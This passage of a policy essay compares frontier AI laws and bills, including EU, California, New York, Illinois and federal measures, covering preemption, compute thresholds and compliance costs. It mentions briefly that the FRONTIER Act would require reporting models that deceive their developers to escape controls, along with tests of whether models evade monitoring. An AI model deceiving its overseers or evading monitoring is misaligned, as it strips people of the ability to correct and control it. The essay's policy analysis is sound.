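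The legal basis also made the duty easy to remove, because a president can revoke an executive order without the vote of Congress needed to repeal a statute. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but the rule was unfinished when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The duty had lasted less than fifteen months.

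### "Mandatory self-regulation" in Europe

In November 2023, during final negotiations over the EU's AI Act, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper on general-purpose models. The European Parliament wanted the Act to impose binding duties on developers of these models. The three governments opposed what they called untested norms and asked instead for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". They argued that the risks lay in how AI is used rather than in the technology itself. France and Germany also hoped that their own young developers, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha, would compete with the American companies.

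Under their plan, every developer would publish a model card, a document describing what a model can do and where it fails. A public body could check the cards. There would be no penalties at first, though the EU might add them later if companies kept breaking the code. The plan was therefore mandatory only in a weak sense. It had the persuasion at the bottom of Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid but not the penalties at the top, so a developer that ignored a warning would have had little to fear.

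In the political agreement of 8 December, negotiators decided that codes were not enough. All developers of general-purpose models must write technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on their models, have a policy for obeying copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. The negotiators kept codes as a way for developers to show that they meet these duties, and kept the lighter treatment of most models.

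The code of practice appeared on 10 July 2025. Its chapter on safety and security, which applies only to the most powerful models, brings enforced self-regulation into the European system. A developer writes a framework that sets out which risks it will accept and which safeguards it will use, and sends it to the Commission's AI Office. Before releasing a model, the developer also sends the office a report on how it applied the framework.

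The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission's power to fine developers began a year later. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to make models that were already on the market comply. The three governments thus got something like the penalty-free period they had asked for, but with a fixed end date.

### California's second attempt

California first tried to regulate the outcome with SB 1047, which its legislature passed in August 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, write a safety protocol, be able to shut a model down completely and hire an outside auditor every year. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and that it could give the public a false sense of security.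 Critics quoted by the Carnegie Endowment (2025) feared that the bill's measure of a frontier model would become obsolete, catching routine development and missing smaller but dangerous models.

Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) offered lawmakers principles without taking a side on any particular bill. The Carnegie Endowment observed that state legislators were meanwhile moving away from liability and towards transparency, partly because of the fight over SB 1047.

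Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. It must also publish a report with each new frontier model, report serious safety incidents to the state, and give employees a way to raise concerns without punishment. SB 53 imposes no general duty of reasonable care and does not require audits or the ability to shut a model down. A court applying SB 53 mostly asks whether the developer followed its own framework, whereas under SB 1047 it could have asked whether the developer had been careful enough.

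### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE, in June 2025. The original text barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to bring it much closer to SB 53. The amended law drops the ban on releasing such models and cuts the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, but it creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

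Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, which went beyond the other two states' laws by requiring independent audits. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, from FPF, a nonprofit that studies privacy and technology law, compares the state laws with an early federal draft.

| Law or bill | Main duties | Deadline for reporting incidents | Highest penalty | Who verifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its code | Assess and reduce systemic risks; send a framework and model reports to the AI Office | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The AI Office, and in many cases outside evaluators |
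| California, SB 53 | Publish a framework and follow it; publish a report on each new model | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation | Nobody routinely; the attorney general can sue |
| New York, RAISE as amended | Much the same, plus filings on who owns the company | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | A state office, which can also make rules |
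| Illinois, SB 315 | Much the same as New York | 72 hours | $3 million for later violations | Independent auditors |
| FRONTIER Act, July text (not law) | Publish a framework that meets federal minimums, and follow it | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an emergency order | Independent auditors, and licensed assessors for the largest developers |

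The penalties differ more than the duties. For a developer with yearly revenue of $20 billion, a 3% fine would be $600 million. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, so the state would have to prove 600 violations to reach that sum. A single breach of the FRONTIER Act that lasted a year could cost the developer $365 million. None of the American laws already passed has a penalty large enough to matter to a company of this size unless violations multiply, and bad publicity may be a bigger deterrent.

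*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market think tank AEI, argues that compulsory transparency is the right place to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, even though the federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI. But agreement among legislators isn't evidence that the frameworks reduce risk. These laws are appealing partly because they require a document that most large developers had already written.

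### The House proposals of 2026

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The 269-page draft, which also covered jobs and cybersecurity, would require large developers to publish safety frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million a day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Groups representing industry, civil society and labour opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. LawAI, a legal research institute, called the draft the best federal attempt so far but thought Congress should not pass it without stronger federal powers.

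In July the sponsors moved the parts on frontier models into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, and tightened some of them. The new bill gave developers 72 hours to report most incidents, down from 15 days in the June draft. It also required them to report some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape controls. FPF had noted that the June draft left these cases out.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) distinguishes compliance audits from adequacy assessments. Every large developer would need a yearly compliance audit to check whether it had followed its own framework. Only the very largest developers would also need an adequacy assessment, which evaluates whether the framework is good enough. An organisation licensed by the Commerce Department would carry out the assessment and report at least every six months.

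The bill requires a model to be safe enough that its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose an assessor expects a model to bring benefits worth $50 billion. If the model has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $10 billion and the model passes. If the chance is 10%, the expected damage is $100 billion and it fails. Nobody can measure such a probability well enough to tell 1% from 10%, so two honest assessors could reach opposite results. The test also weighs benefits that go largely to the developer and its customers against harms that fall on other people.

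The bill's penalties resemble Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid more closely than any state law's do. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the commerce secretary could suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could demand a hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Wilfully defying an order would be a crime. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on these grounds, which would limit the kind of improvised power the administration used against Anthropic's models in June.

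In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation found the new bill better than the June draft but objected that it gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. This is a weakness in a law based on company documents, because employees are often the first to know when a company isn't following them.

Trahan revised the bill in November, and her version no longer overrides stronger state laws.

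The SAFE AI Act comes from another bipartisan group. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced the bill's outline on 19 November. The outline includes required safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers. The sponsors had a discussion draft by early December.

None of these proposals is close to passage. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action after the House referred the July bill to two committees on 23 July. The June text never got beyond a draft. Any bill that Congress does not pass by 3 January 2027 expires with the current session, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

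### Preemption

Preemption means that a federal law displaces state law on the same subject. Congress can write a law as a floor, which lets states add stricter rules, or as a ceiling, which bars them from doing so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The House proposals of 2026 all dealt with preemption more narrowly, and in different ways.

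| Proposal | Effect on state law |
|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft, June | Displaces laws that specifically regulate the development of models, for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Displaces state duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act, November revision | Lets stronger state laws stand |
| SAFE AI Act | Sets a floor and lets states go further |

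The June draft would have affected more than SB 53 and similar laws. In a question-and-answer document, the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) listed among the affected laws a California law that makes developers of any size publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on watermarks for AI content. The July bill would not have affected laws on those subjects, laws that protect children, or rules on how businesses use AI.

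Supporters of preemption point out that AI models cross state lines. Biometric Update reported that the White House calls AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that states should not regulate. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, Thierer counted more than 1,000 AI bills across the country, including over 130 in New York. He argued that a developer selling nationwide has to obey the strictest large state, so legislators in Sacramento and Albany end up deciding for everyone. Representative Scott Peters made a similar point for the FRONTIER Act in *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, a release from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan that praised uniform standards over a "fifty-state patchwork".

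Brad Carson, ARI's president, told Roll Call that the June draft would turn a minimum set by state laws into a federal maximum and stop states from responding to new harms. He said states had often acted on technology while Congress stalled. LawAI wanted preemption to be narrower but did not reject it altogether.

The complaint that state laws create a patchwork is weak against the three now in force. Their duties are so similar that one framework could largely satisfy all of them, and a developer that reports every incident within 72 hours, and emergencies within a day, would meet each state's deadline. The complaint is much stronger against a state law that controls how developers train models. A company cannot easily train the same model one way for California and another for Texas, so a ban in one state could change what people get in all fifty, though most of them cannot vote in the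 state that passed it. That is a good reason for Congress to set the rules on training, but it does not justify displacing state rules before Congress has put equally strong ones in their place.

Courts would also have to decide where development ends. FPF gives the example of chatbot laws. A state could probably still regulate how a company offers a chatbot to the public, but a law requiring changes to the model's training or testing before release might be barred as regulation of development.

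### A weak policy, followed perfectly

An obvious weakness of enforced self-regulation is that a company can write weak rules for itself. A hypothetical developer, Alder, publishes a framework covering every subject on California's list. It promises to test its models once a year for help with biological weapons, and to hold a model back only if it can guide a complete novice through every step. Its next model greatly helps trained biologists but can guide novices only halfway. Alder runs the test, publishes the result honestly and releases the model, as its framework allows.

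Alder has complied with SB 53, but a more careful rival that promised twelve tests a year and ran eleven would have broken its own framework. The rival could face a fine of up to $1 million, although it tested eleven times as often as Alder. SB 53, like the FTC's power over deceptive promises, gives a cautious lawyer reason to advise both companies to promise less. Companies can also keep their more ambitious promises out of the enforceable document. Anthropic has published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and treats its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary.

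A company that writes its own rules may also claim to know best what they mean. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that the company's framework required. OpenAI denied this, saying that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. Under Ayres and Braithwaite's proposal, a government agency could have asked about that wording before approving it.

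Publication does put some pressure on Alder. Journalists can compare its framework with its rivals', customers can switch to those rivals, and after an accident a victim's lawyer can show a jury how little Alder had promised. If Alder weakens its framework further, SB 53 requires it to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. But this pressure works slowly, depends on outsiders recognising a weak framework, and would not keep the model off the market.

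European law gives officials more grounds to act. Alder must assess and reduce systemic risks whatever its framework says, so the Commission could find the framework inadequate, demand better safeguards and, if necessary, restrict or withdraw the model. The AI Office would still have to decide that Alder's threshold was too high and defend that decision in court.

Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a Commerce Department official would set minimum requirements for frameworks, which could rule out a threshold like Alder's, and an adequacy assessor could criticise such a threshold. But if Alder were large but not among the very largest companies, it would need only the compliance audit, which it would pass. Even an assessor that found the framework inadequate would start by recommending corrections, and would have to refer the case to the commerce secretary only if it found an imminent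 catastrophic risk. The bill's effect therefore depends heavily on the minimum requirements, which officials would write after the bill passed.

Many safety advocates no longer want companies to write the standards. In September 2026, ARI and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, urged the Senate in a letter to have the government set binding standards and require independent audits (ARI 2026). Such standards could catch Alder, but lawmakers would again have to write a good test into law, which is difficult. As with a first licence, the first standards would probably have to focus on conduct that officials can already check, such as how often a developer tests.

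California has begun to move the same way. In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, including its "kill switch". Kuang's *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026) attributes the order to alarm over incidents with rogue AI. The recommendations came out on 18 November, and the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) presented them as the next steps on mandatory standards. According to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026), they include independent oversight, enforceable safety standards, emergency shutdowns and a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. These are still only recommendations, but Governor-elect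 Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January.

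## Where to draw the line between large and small developers

Most laws and bills on frontier AI place their heaviest duties on large developers of powerful models, so lawmakers have to define both "large" and "powerful". At the May 2023 hearing, Senator Jon Ossoff told Altman that any law would need a section on what it regulated and asked him to "take a stab at it".

In Hendrix's transcript, Altman said he wanted the strictest rules to spare smaller companies, open-source projects and researchers working at a smaller scale. He said the easiest way to draw the line was by the amount of computing power that went into a model, though lawmakers would have to move it as researchers found more efficient algorithms. He would have preferred a line based on what a model can do, which he thought would be harder to draw but more accurate.

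Ossoff asked Altman which abilities he had in mind. Altman wanted to send an answer later, but when pressed, he named the ability to manipulate what people do or believe and the ability to help create new biological agents. Both are hard to turn into a legal test. Almost any chatbot can change somebody's mind about something, so a law on persuasion would have to specify how many people a model must be able to persuade and by how much. The biological line is clearer, but Anthropic's laboratory trial showed that a developer can run a long study and still not know whether its model has crossed it.

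### Counting the operations

For a language model, two numbers give a good estimate of training compute. N is the number of parameters, which are the model's individual weights. D is the number of tokens, the words and pieces of words in the training text. The estimate is:

C = 6ND

The 6 is roughly the number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. The computer first multiplies by every parameter and adds up the results, which takes two operations per parameter. It then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more.

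Meta trained its largest Llama 2 model, which had 70 billion parameters, on 2 trillion tokens. Multiplying the parameters by the tokens and then by 6 gives an estimate of the training compute, 8.4 × 10²³ operations. The largest Llama 3.1 model, which Meta released a year later, had 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens, which gives about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. It had nearly six times the parameters and nearly eight times the training text, so it took about 45 times the compute.

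| Model | Training compute | Against the EU's 10²⁵ | Against the US order's 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 8.4 × 10²³ | About one-twelfth | Less than one-hundredth |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Nearly four times | A little over one-third |

The larger Llama model is therefore above the European threshold and below the American one. To reach the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations with the same number of parameters, Meta would have needed to train it on about 41 trillion tokens.

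The formula is rough. For the many newer models that use only some of their parameters for each token, N should count only those parameters. The formula also leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model attempts tasks and the developer's software strengthens whatever worked. But an official can check the result against the hardware. If 20,000 chips each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second for 60 days, the total is about 4.1 × 10²⁵ operations. Developers have to choose a model's size and reserve the chips in advance, so they can do either calculation before training starts.

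### The numbers in the laws

*Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) contrasts the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ training operations with the 10²⁶ that California and New York use. Some laws add a second condition.

| Law or order | Threshold | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order of 2023 | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for a model trained mainly on biological sequences | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations for the duties on systemic risk | In force |
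| SB 1047, California | 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of training compute | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| SB 53, California | 10²⁶ operations, plus more than $500 million in yearly revenue for the heaviest duties | In force |
| RAISE, New York | 10²⁶ operations | In force from January 2027 |

Most supporters of SB 1047 treated the threshold of 10²⁶ operations as a rough way to catch the generation of models after GPT-4, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. Nobody had found that models become dangerous at that level. The executive order set a separate threshold for biology a thousand times lower, because a specialised model can be dangerous in its own field without being large.

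An amendment to SB 1047 added the $100 million condition to keep the bill from covering routine models as compute got cheaper. The amended bill would have stopped covering a model trained with exactly 10²⁶ operations once that much compute cost less than $100 million.

The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations poses systemic risk, but its developer can argue that it lacks the abilities that create such risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, notes that the Commission can amend the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, whereas SB 53 requires only a yearly reassessment. The center wants Congress to have federal experts develop a definition that changes with models' abilities.

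An American agency may have trouble keeping such a definition current because of two changes in how courts treat agencies, which the Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* discusses. Judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, and under the "major questions doctrine" an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it decides a matter of great economic or political importance. Congress could reduce the risk by stating plainly that the agency may change the threshold.

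### Compute, capability, spending and revenue

| Threshold | Measurable before training? | Hard to evade? | Tracks danger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, from the plan for the model or the hardware | Partly, because developers can dispute what counts | Fairly well in 2023, much less well by 2026 |
| Tested capability | No, since there is no finished model to test | Partly, because a developer can avoid looking | Best of the four, if the tests are good |
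| Spending on AI research | Yes, from last year's accounts and this year's budget | Fairly, if the law counts related companies together | Indirectly, through who works at the frontier |
| Company revenue | Yes, from the accounts | Fairly, under the same condition | Hardly at all |

Capability comes closest to what lawmakers care about, but it is a poor way to decide which developers a law's first duties apply to. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a dangerous ability may emerge during training, when it is hardest to measure. Worse, if finding a dangerous ability brings a developer under the law, the developer has a reason not to look for one. A law can remove much of that incentive by using a different threshold to decide who must test, and using capability only to decide what happens after a bad result.

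Revenue mostly indicates whether a company can afford to comply. A laboratory funded by investors could train the most powerful model in the world and sell nothing. SB 53 therefore uses revenue only alongside compute. A start-up that trains a model above 10²⁶ operations but earns less than $500 million has lighter duties under the law. This protects small firms, but because the heaviest duties apply only to developers that meet both conditions, a company with billions in revenue avoids them if all its models are below 10²⁶, even if one of those models is dangerous.

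A model's compute total depends on which operations are counted, even though compute looks like the most objective of the four measures. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model on text, 1.5 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning and 1 × 10²⁵ to generate some of the training text with another model. The total is 1.05 × 10²⁶, just above the American line. Without the operations that produced the synthetic text, it is 9.5 × 10²⁵, just below. SB 53 includes reinforcement learning and later changes to a model, but Ball and Ramakrishnan list other cases that a definition would have to address, such as failed training runs and models that keep learning after release. States could treat these cases differently, so the same model might be above 10²⁶ in one state and below it in another.

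*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes seven principles for counting costs and compute consistently and in ways that are harder to game. The principles are also meant to avoid discouraging safety work. If safety training counted towards the total, for instance, a developer just under the threshold could stay there by doing less of it.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

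Ball and Ramakrishnan would mostly avoid these disputes by regulating the company. Their sample wording for a law would cover any developer that spent more than an illustrative $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They published the paper in July 2025, after Ball had joined the White House science office, though he wrote his part before joining. They estimated that five to ten American firms were producing frontier systems.

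Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that AI developers resemble banks more than drug manufacturers, because they keep changing their systems and use some of them internally. Regulators can approve drugs one at a time because nothing a manufacturer does after a drug leaves the factory generally makes it riskier. But a bank's products can become dangerous overnight if the bank mismanages itself, so regulators supervise the whole institution.

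Regulating the company also better addresses risks that don't come from any single model. A developer might fail to protect an algorithm that would let a foreign government build its own powerful models, or hire an employee who sabotages its safety systems. Two models that are safe separately might be dangerous together, if one can act on its own and the other can provide instructions for making a pathogen. Supervising the company also makes it less important to decide when an updated model becomes a new one, because the company could report at fixed intervals on any dangerous abilities it had found in any of its systems.

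A company could try to avoid a spending test by spreading its spending over several subsidiaries. Courts and bank regulators already have ways of treating companies under common control as one, and Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the tactic to be obvious in an industry with so few large firms. They find it harder to answer the objection that a spending test ignores small developers with dangerous models. They concede that if many firms could build a model that helped people make biological weapons, a law for the top ten would miss most of them. They think the largest developers would still need special supervision in that case, because the newest dangers would probably appear in their models first, but they admit they have no very good answer for the other developers.

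SB 27, a bill introduced in California in December 2026, comes close to their proposal. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes its strictest category as developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research, including staff pay and compute, over the past 12 months and have trained at least one model above 10²⁵ operations. This fairly low compute threshold excludes companies that spend heavily without training a large model. The developer's other models do not have to meet a threshold. Lifland and colleagues support the bill and have advised one of the organisations sponsoring it.

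### Why a fixed number ages

As Altman expected, better algorithms let developers get the same abilities from less compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put models and benchmarks from different years on one scale, and estimated that algorithms were becoming about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, here is how much compute a developer would need to match a model that took 10²⁶ operations in October 2023, when Biden signed his order:

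| Date | Compute needed for the same abilities |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10²⁶ |
| October 2024 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| October 2025 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| October 2026 | 4.6 × 10²³ |

The last figure is lower than the compute Meta used for Llama 2. The table is only a rough guide, since progress is uneven and helps some abilities more than others. Even so, at this rate an ability that first appears at 10²⁶ operations would be available at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ only about 15 months later.

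Distillation lets a developer get around a compute threshold more directly. The developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, which gives the small model much of the large one's skill. If the large model took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train and the small one took 10²⁴, a threshold set between those figures would cover only the large model. For this reason, New York's original RAISE bill covered some distilled models if the compute used to distill them cost more than $5 million.

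Some models also gain ability from computation after training. In September 2024, the month Newsom vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Producing one token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model with 100 billion parameters uses about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations to write 1,000 tokens, and about a hundred times as many if it works through 100,000 tokens first. The extra reasoning often improves the answer but does not add to training compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan think o1-mini, a smaller version that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, would almost certainly have fallen outside SB 1047.

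As chips get cheaper, more models cross any fixed compute threshold. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would be trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 with more than 10²⁶. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, concludes from its own projections that regulators must either deal with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time. Kumar and Manning expected that a moving threshold, covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, would capture only about 14 to 16 models a year.

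Raising the compute threshold keeps the number of regulated models manageable, but better algorithms are a reason to lower it. If a regulator raises the threshold to match the largest training runs, it will gradually stop monitoring abilities that were alarming two years earlier, while many more developers acquire them. That may be acceptable for risks that appear first in the newest models. It makes little sense for biological weapons, which remain just as deadly after better models appear.

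### Frontier models below 10²⁶

On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) added that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute were typically too high. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish clarified that the figure includes training after the first stage, which SB 53 also counts.

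Suppose a developer releases five models in a year, four trained with 6 × 10²⁵ operations each and a fifth with 2 × 10²⁶. If a law applies only to models above 10²⁶ operations, it covers the fifth model but not the others, even if one of them is the best in the world at hacking when it comes out. If the developer never trains the fifth model, it has no duties under the law. Its models can also keep improving while staying below the threshold. If training became six times as efficient by next year, a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations would match one that needs 5.4 × 10²⁶ today.

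Anthropic may still fall under the existing laws, because Kaplan wrote only "most". As a reply to backslashN's post points out, the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more. But his statement is strong evidence against relying on a single test of 10²⁶, because it comes from the one organisation that knows the figures. It also weakens forecasts of how many models will cross each line, since forecasters often had to estimate how much compute a closed model used. A developer can measure its compute before training, but officials can rely on the number only if the law makes the developer report it.

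Kaplan was replying to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had proposed pretraining loss as another measure in November. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so a lower loss is better. Pachocki suggested that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on loss, and cross each limit only after reaching a milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. Loss falls with better algorithms as well as more compute, so it avoids part of the ageing problem.

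But loss does not measure what a model learns later. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that three Claude Sonnet models, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own index of abilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. The companies measure loss on different data, and the index scores came from different test settings, so small gaps mean little. The comparison of the three Claude models is more useful because it stays within one company. Kaplan also fears that a limit on loss would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which could bring new safety problems. Anthropic would combine tests of finished models, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI contributes to building its successors.

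The simplest fix for an American law is a lower threshold. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticised a proposed threshold of 10²⁵ operations on 30 November, saying it would burden smaller developers. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he put it about 100 times below the roughly 10²⁷ operations of leading models. Kaplan's disclosure four days later weakened that comparison, because a frontier model that used 6 × 10²⁵ operations is only six times above the proposed threshold, and a much higher one would miss it. Sacks's concern about smaller developers still stands, but it depends on what the law requires of them.

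### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds generally present them as a way to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and rarely claim that compute measures danger. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using compute this way, while updating the threshold and adding other measures as the technology and the market change. According to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), laws use compute mainly because it makes possibly dangerous systems easy to identify in advance. Caputo (2025) adds that regulators can track the chips and electricity behind a large training run and roughly predict what the resulting model will be able to do. Rules based on those resources also fall on big companies, which can best bear the burden. However, Caputo warns that this approach depends on developers continuing to improve models mainly by enlarging the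 first stage of training, and sees growing evidence that they are moving away from that method.

This defence is convincing when crossing the line has mild consequences. Compute is therefore a reasonable basis for a duty to report, but a poor one for a ban. If a developer above the line must only notify a regulator and run standard tests, covering a harmless model by mistake does little damage, and lawmakers can set the threshold low. If the developer needs a licence, the same mistake does far more damage, so lawmakers will want a higher threshold, which lets through more models that are dangerous.

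Regulators also need a way to cover dangerous models that fall below a compute threshold. A company-wide spending test can cover a large developer's efficient models, because a company that uses less compute for each model may still spend billions on experiments and staff. Kaplan himself calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Neither a spending test nor a compute threshold will identify a small team that distils a dangerous model cheaply. To cover that team, a regulator needs the power to apply its rules to a model after tests or an incident reveal a dangerous ability, much as the European Commission can with models trained on less than 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

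Lawmakers could also apply a few duties to all developers. The recommendations that the Governor of California released in November 2026 call for state baseline standards for all AI companies. Altman made a milder version of this point in 2023, when he told the senators that smaller developers would still have to comply with some rules because a smaller model can also cause great harm. Developers cannot avoid a universal duty by staying below a threshold, but the duty also covers university groups and two-person start-ups, so it has to be light enough for them to meet.

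## Compliance costs, small firms and regulatory capture

A duty that OpenAI's lawyers would hardly notice could occupy both founders of a two-person start-up for months. In 2023 people drew two conclusions from this and often conflated them. The first was that rules burden small firms more, even if nobody intends it, and the second was that large AI companies were asking for rules for that reason. Either claim could be true without the other. Researchers can test the first with data on costs and markets. The second is about motives, and the most useful evidence is what companies requested when they didn't expect the public to find out.

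### Costs that do not shrink with the firm

A firm needs one safety framework, one procedure for reporting incidents and at least one lawyer who knows the statute, however few customers it has. Suppose these fixed costs are $2 million a year, and every firm makes a profit of 10% of revenue before paying these costs.

| Yearly revenue | Compliance cost as a share of revenue | Profit before | Profit after |
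|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 20% | $1 million | Loss of $1 million |
| $100 million | 2% | $10 million | $8 million |
| $500 million | 0.4% | $50 million | $48 million |
| $10 billion | 0.02% | $1 billion | $998 million |

The smallest firm pays a thousand times as much for compliance as the largest in proportion to its revenue, and the cost wipes out its profit. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) similarly argues that large companies can better afford compliance for general-purpose AI because much of the cost is fixed.

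The example matters less for frontier models, because a company cannot train one on $10 million a year. If a start-up has raised $1 billion for a training run, $2 million in compliance costs is 0.2% of its budget. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) therefore predicts that compliance would be a small fraction of development costs under a high compute threshold.

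Delay could hurt such a start-up much more than paperwork would. Suppose a licensing agency takes six months to approve a model. An established developer keeps selling its previous model during that time, but a newcomer that has nothing else to sell and spends $20 million a month on staff and chips will use up $120 million.

### The disputed cost of the EU AI Act

*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites the often-repeated estimates that complying with the AI Act could make up as much as 17% of an AI system's total expense and cost up to €400,000 for some types of system. For a firm with revenue of €10 million, €400,000 is 4% of revenue.

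The 17% estimate dates from 2021, when the Act was still a draft, and think tanks soon disagreed about what it meant. The Center for Data Innovation used figures from a study for the European Commission to predict that the Act would cost Europe's economy €31 billion over five years. CEPS, a Brussels think tank that had worked on the study, replied that the 17% applied only to high-risk systems, and only to firms that were not already doing any of the required work.

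CEPS was right that the cost of a law is what it adds to a firm's ordinary spending. If a careful firm already spends 12% of a system's budget on testing and records, and the law requires 17%, the law costs it the extra 5%. Both figures concern rules for high-risk uses such as hiring. The 2021 draft contained no duties for frontier developers, so the figures are of almost no use for estimating what such duties would cost.

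*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) compares these costs with the Act's heaviest fines, €35 million or 7% of worldwide revenue, and predicts that firms will look for ways to obey the letter of the law while avoiding as many of its requirements as possible. Large firms can also pay for better advice on how to do this.

### What happened after the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) offers better evidence because economists could compare markets before and after it took effect on 25 May 2018. It covers firms of every size that handle Europeans' personal data and allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide revenue.

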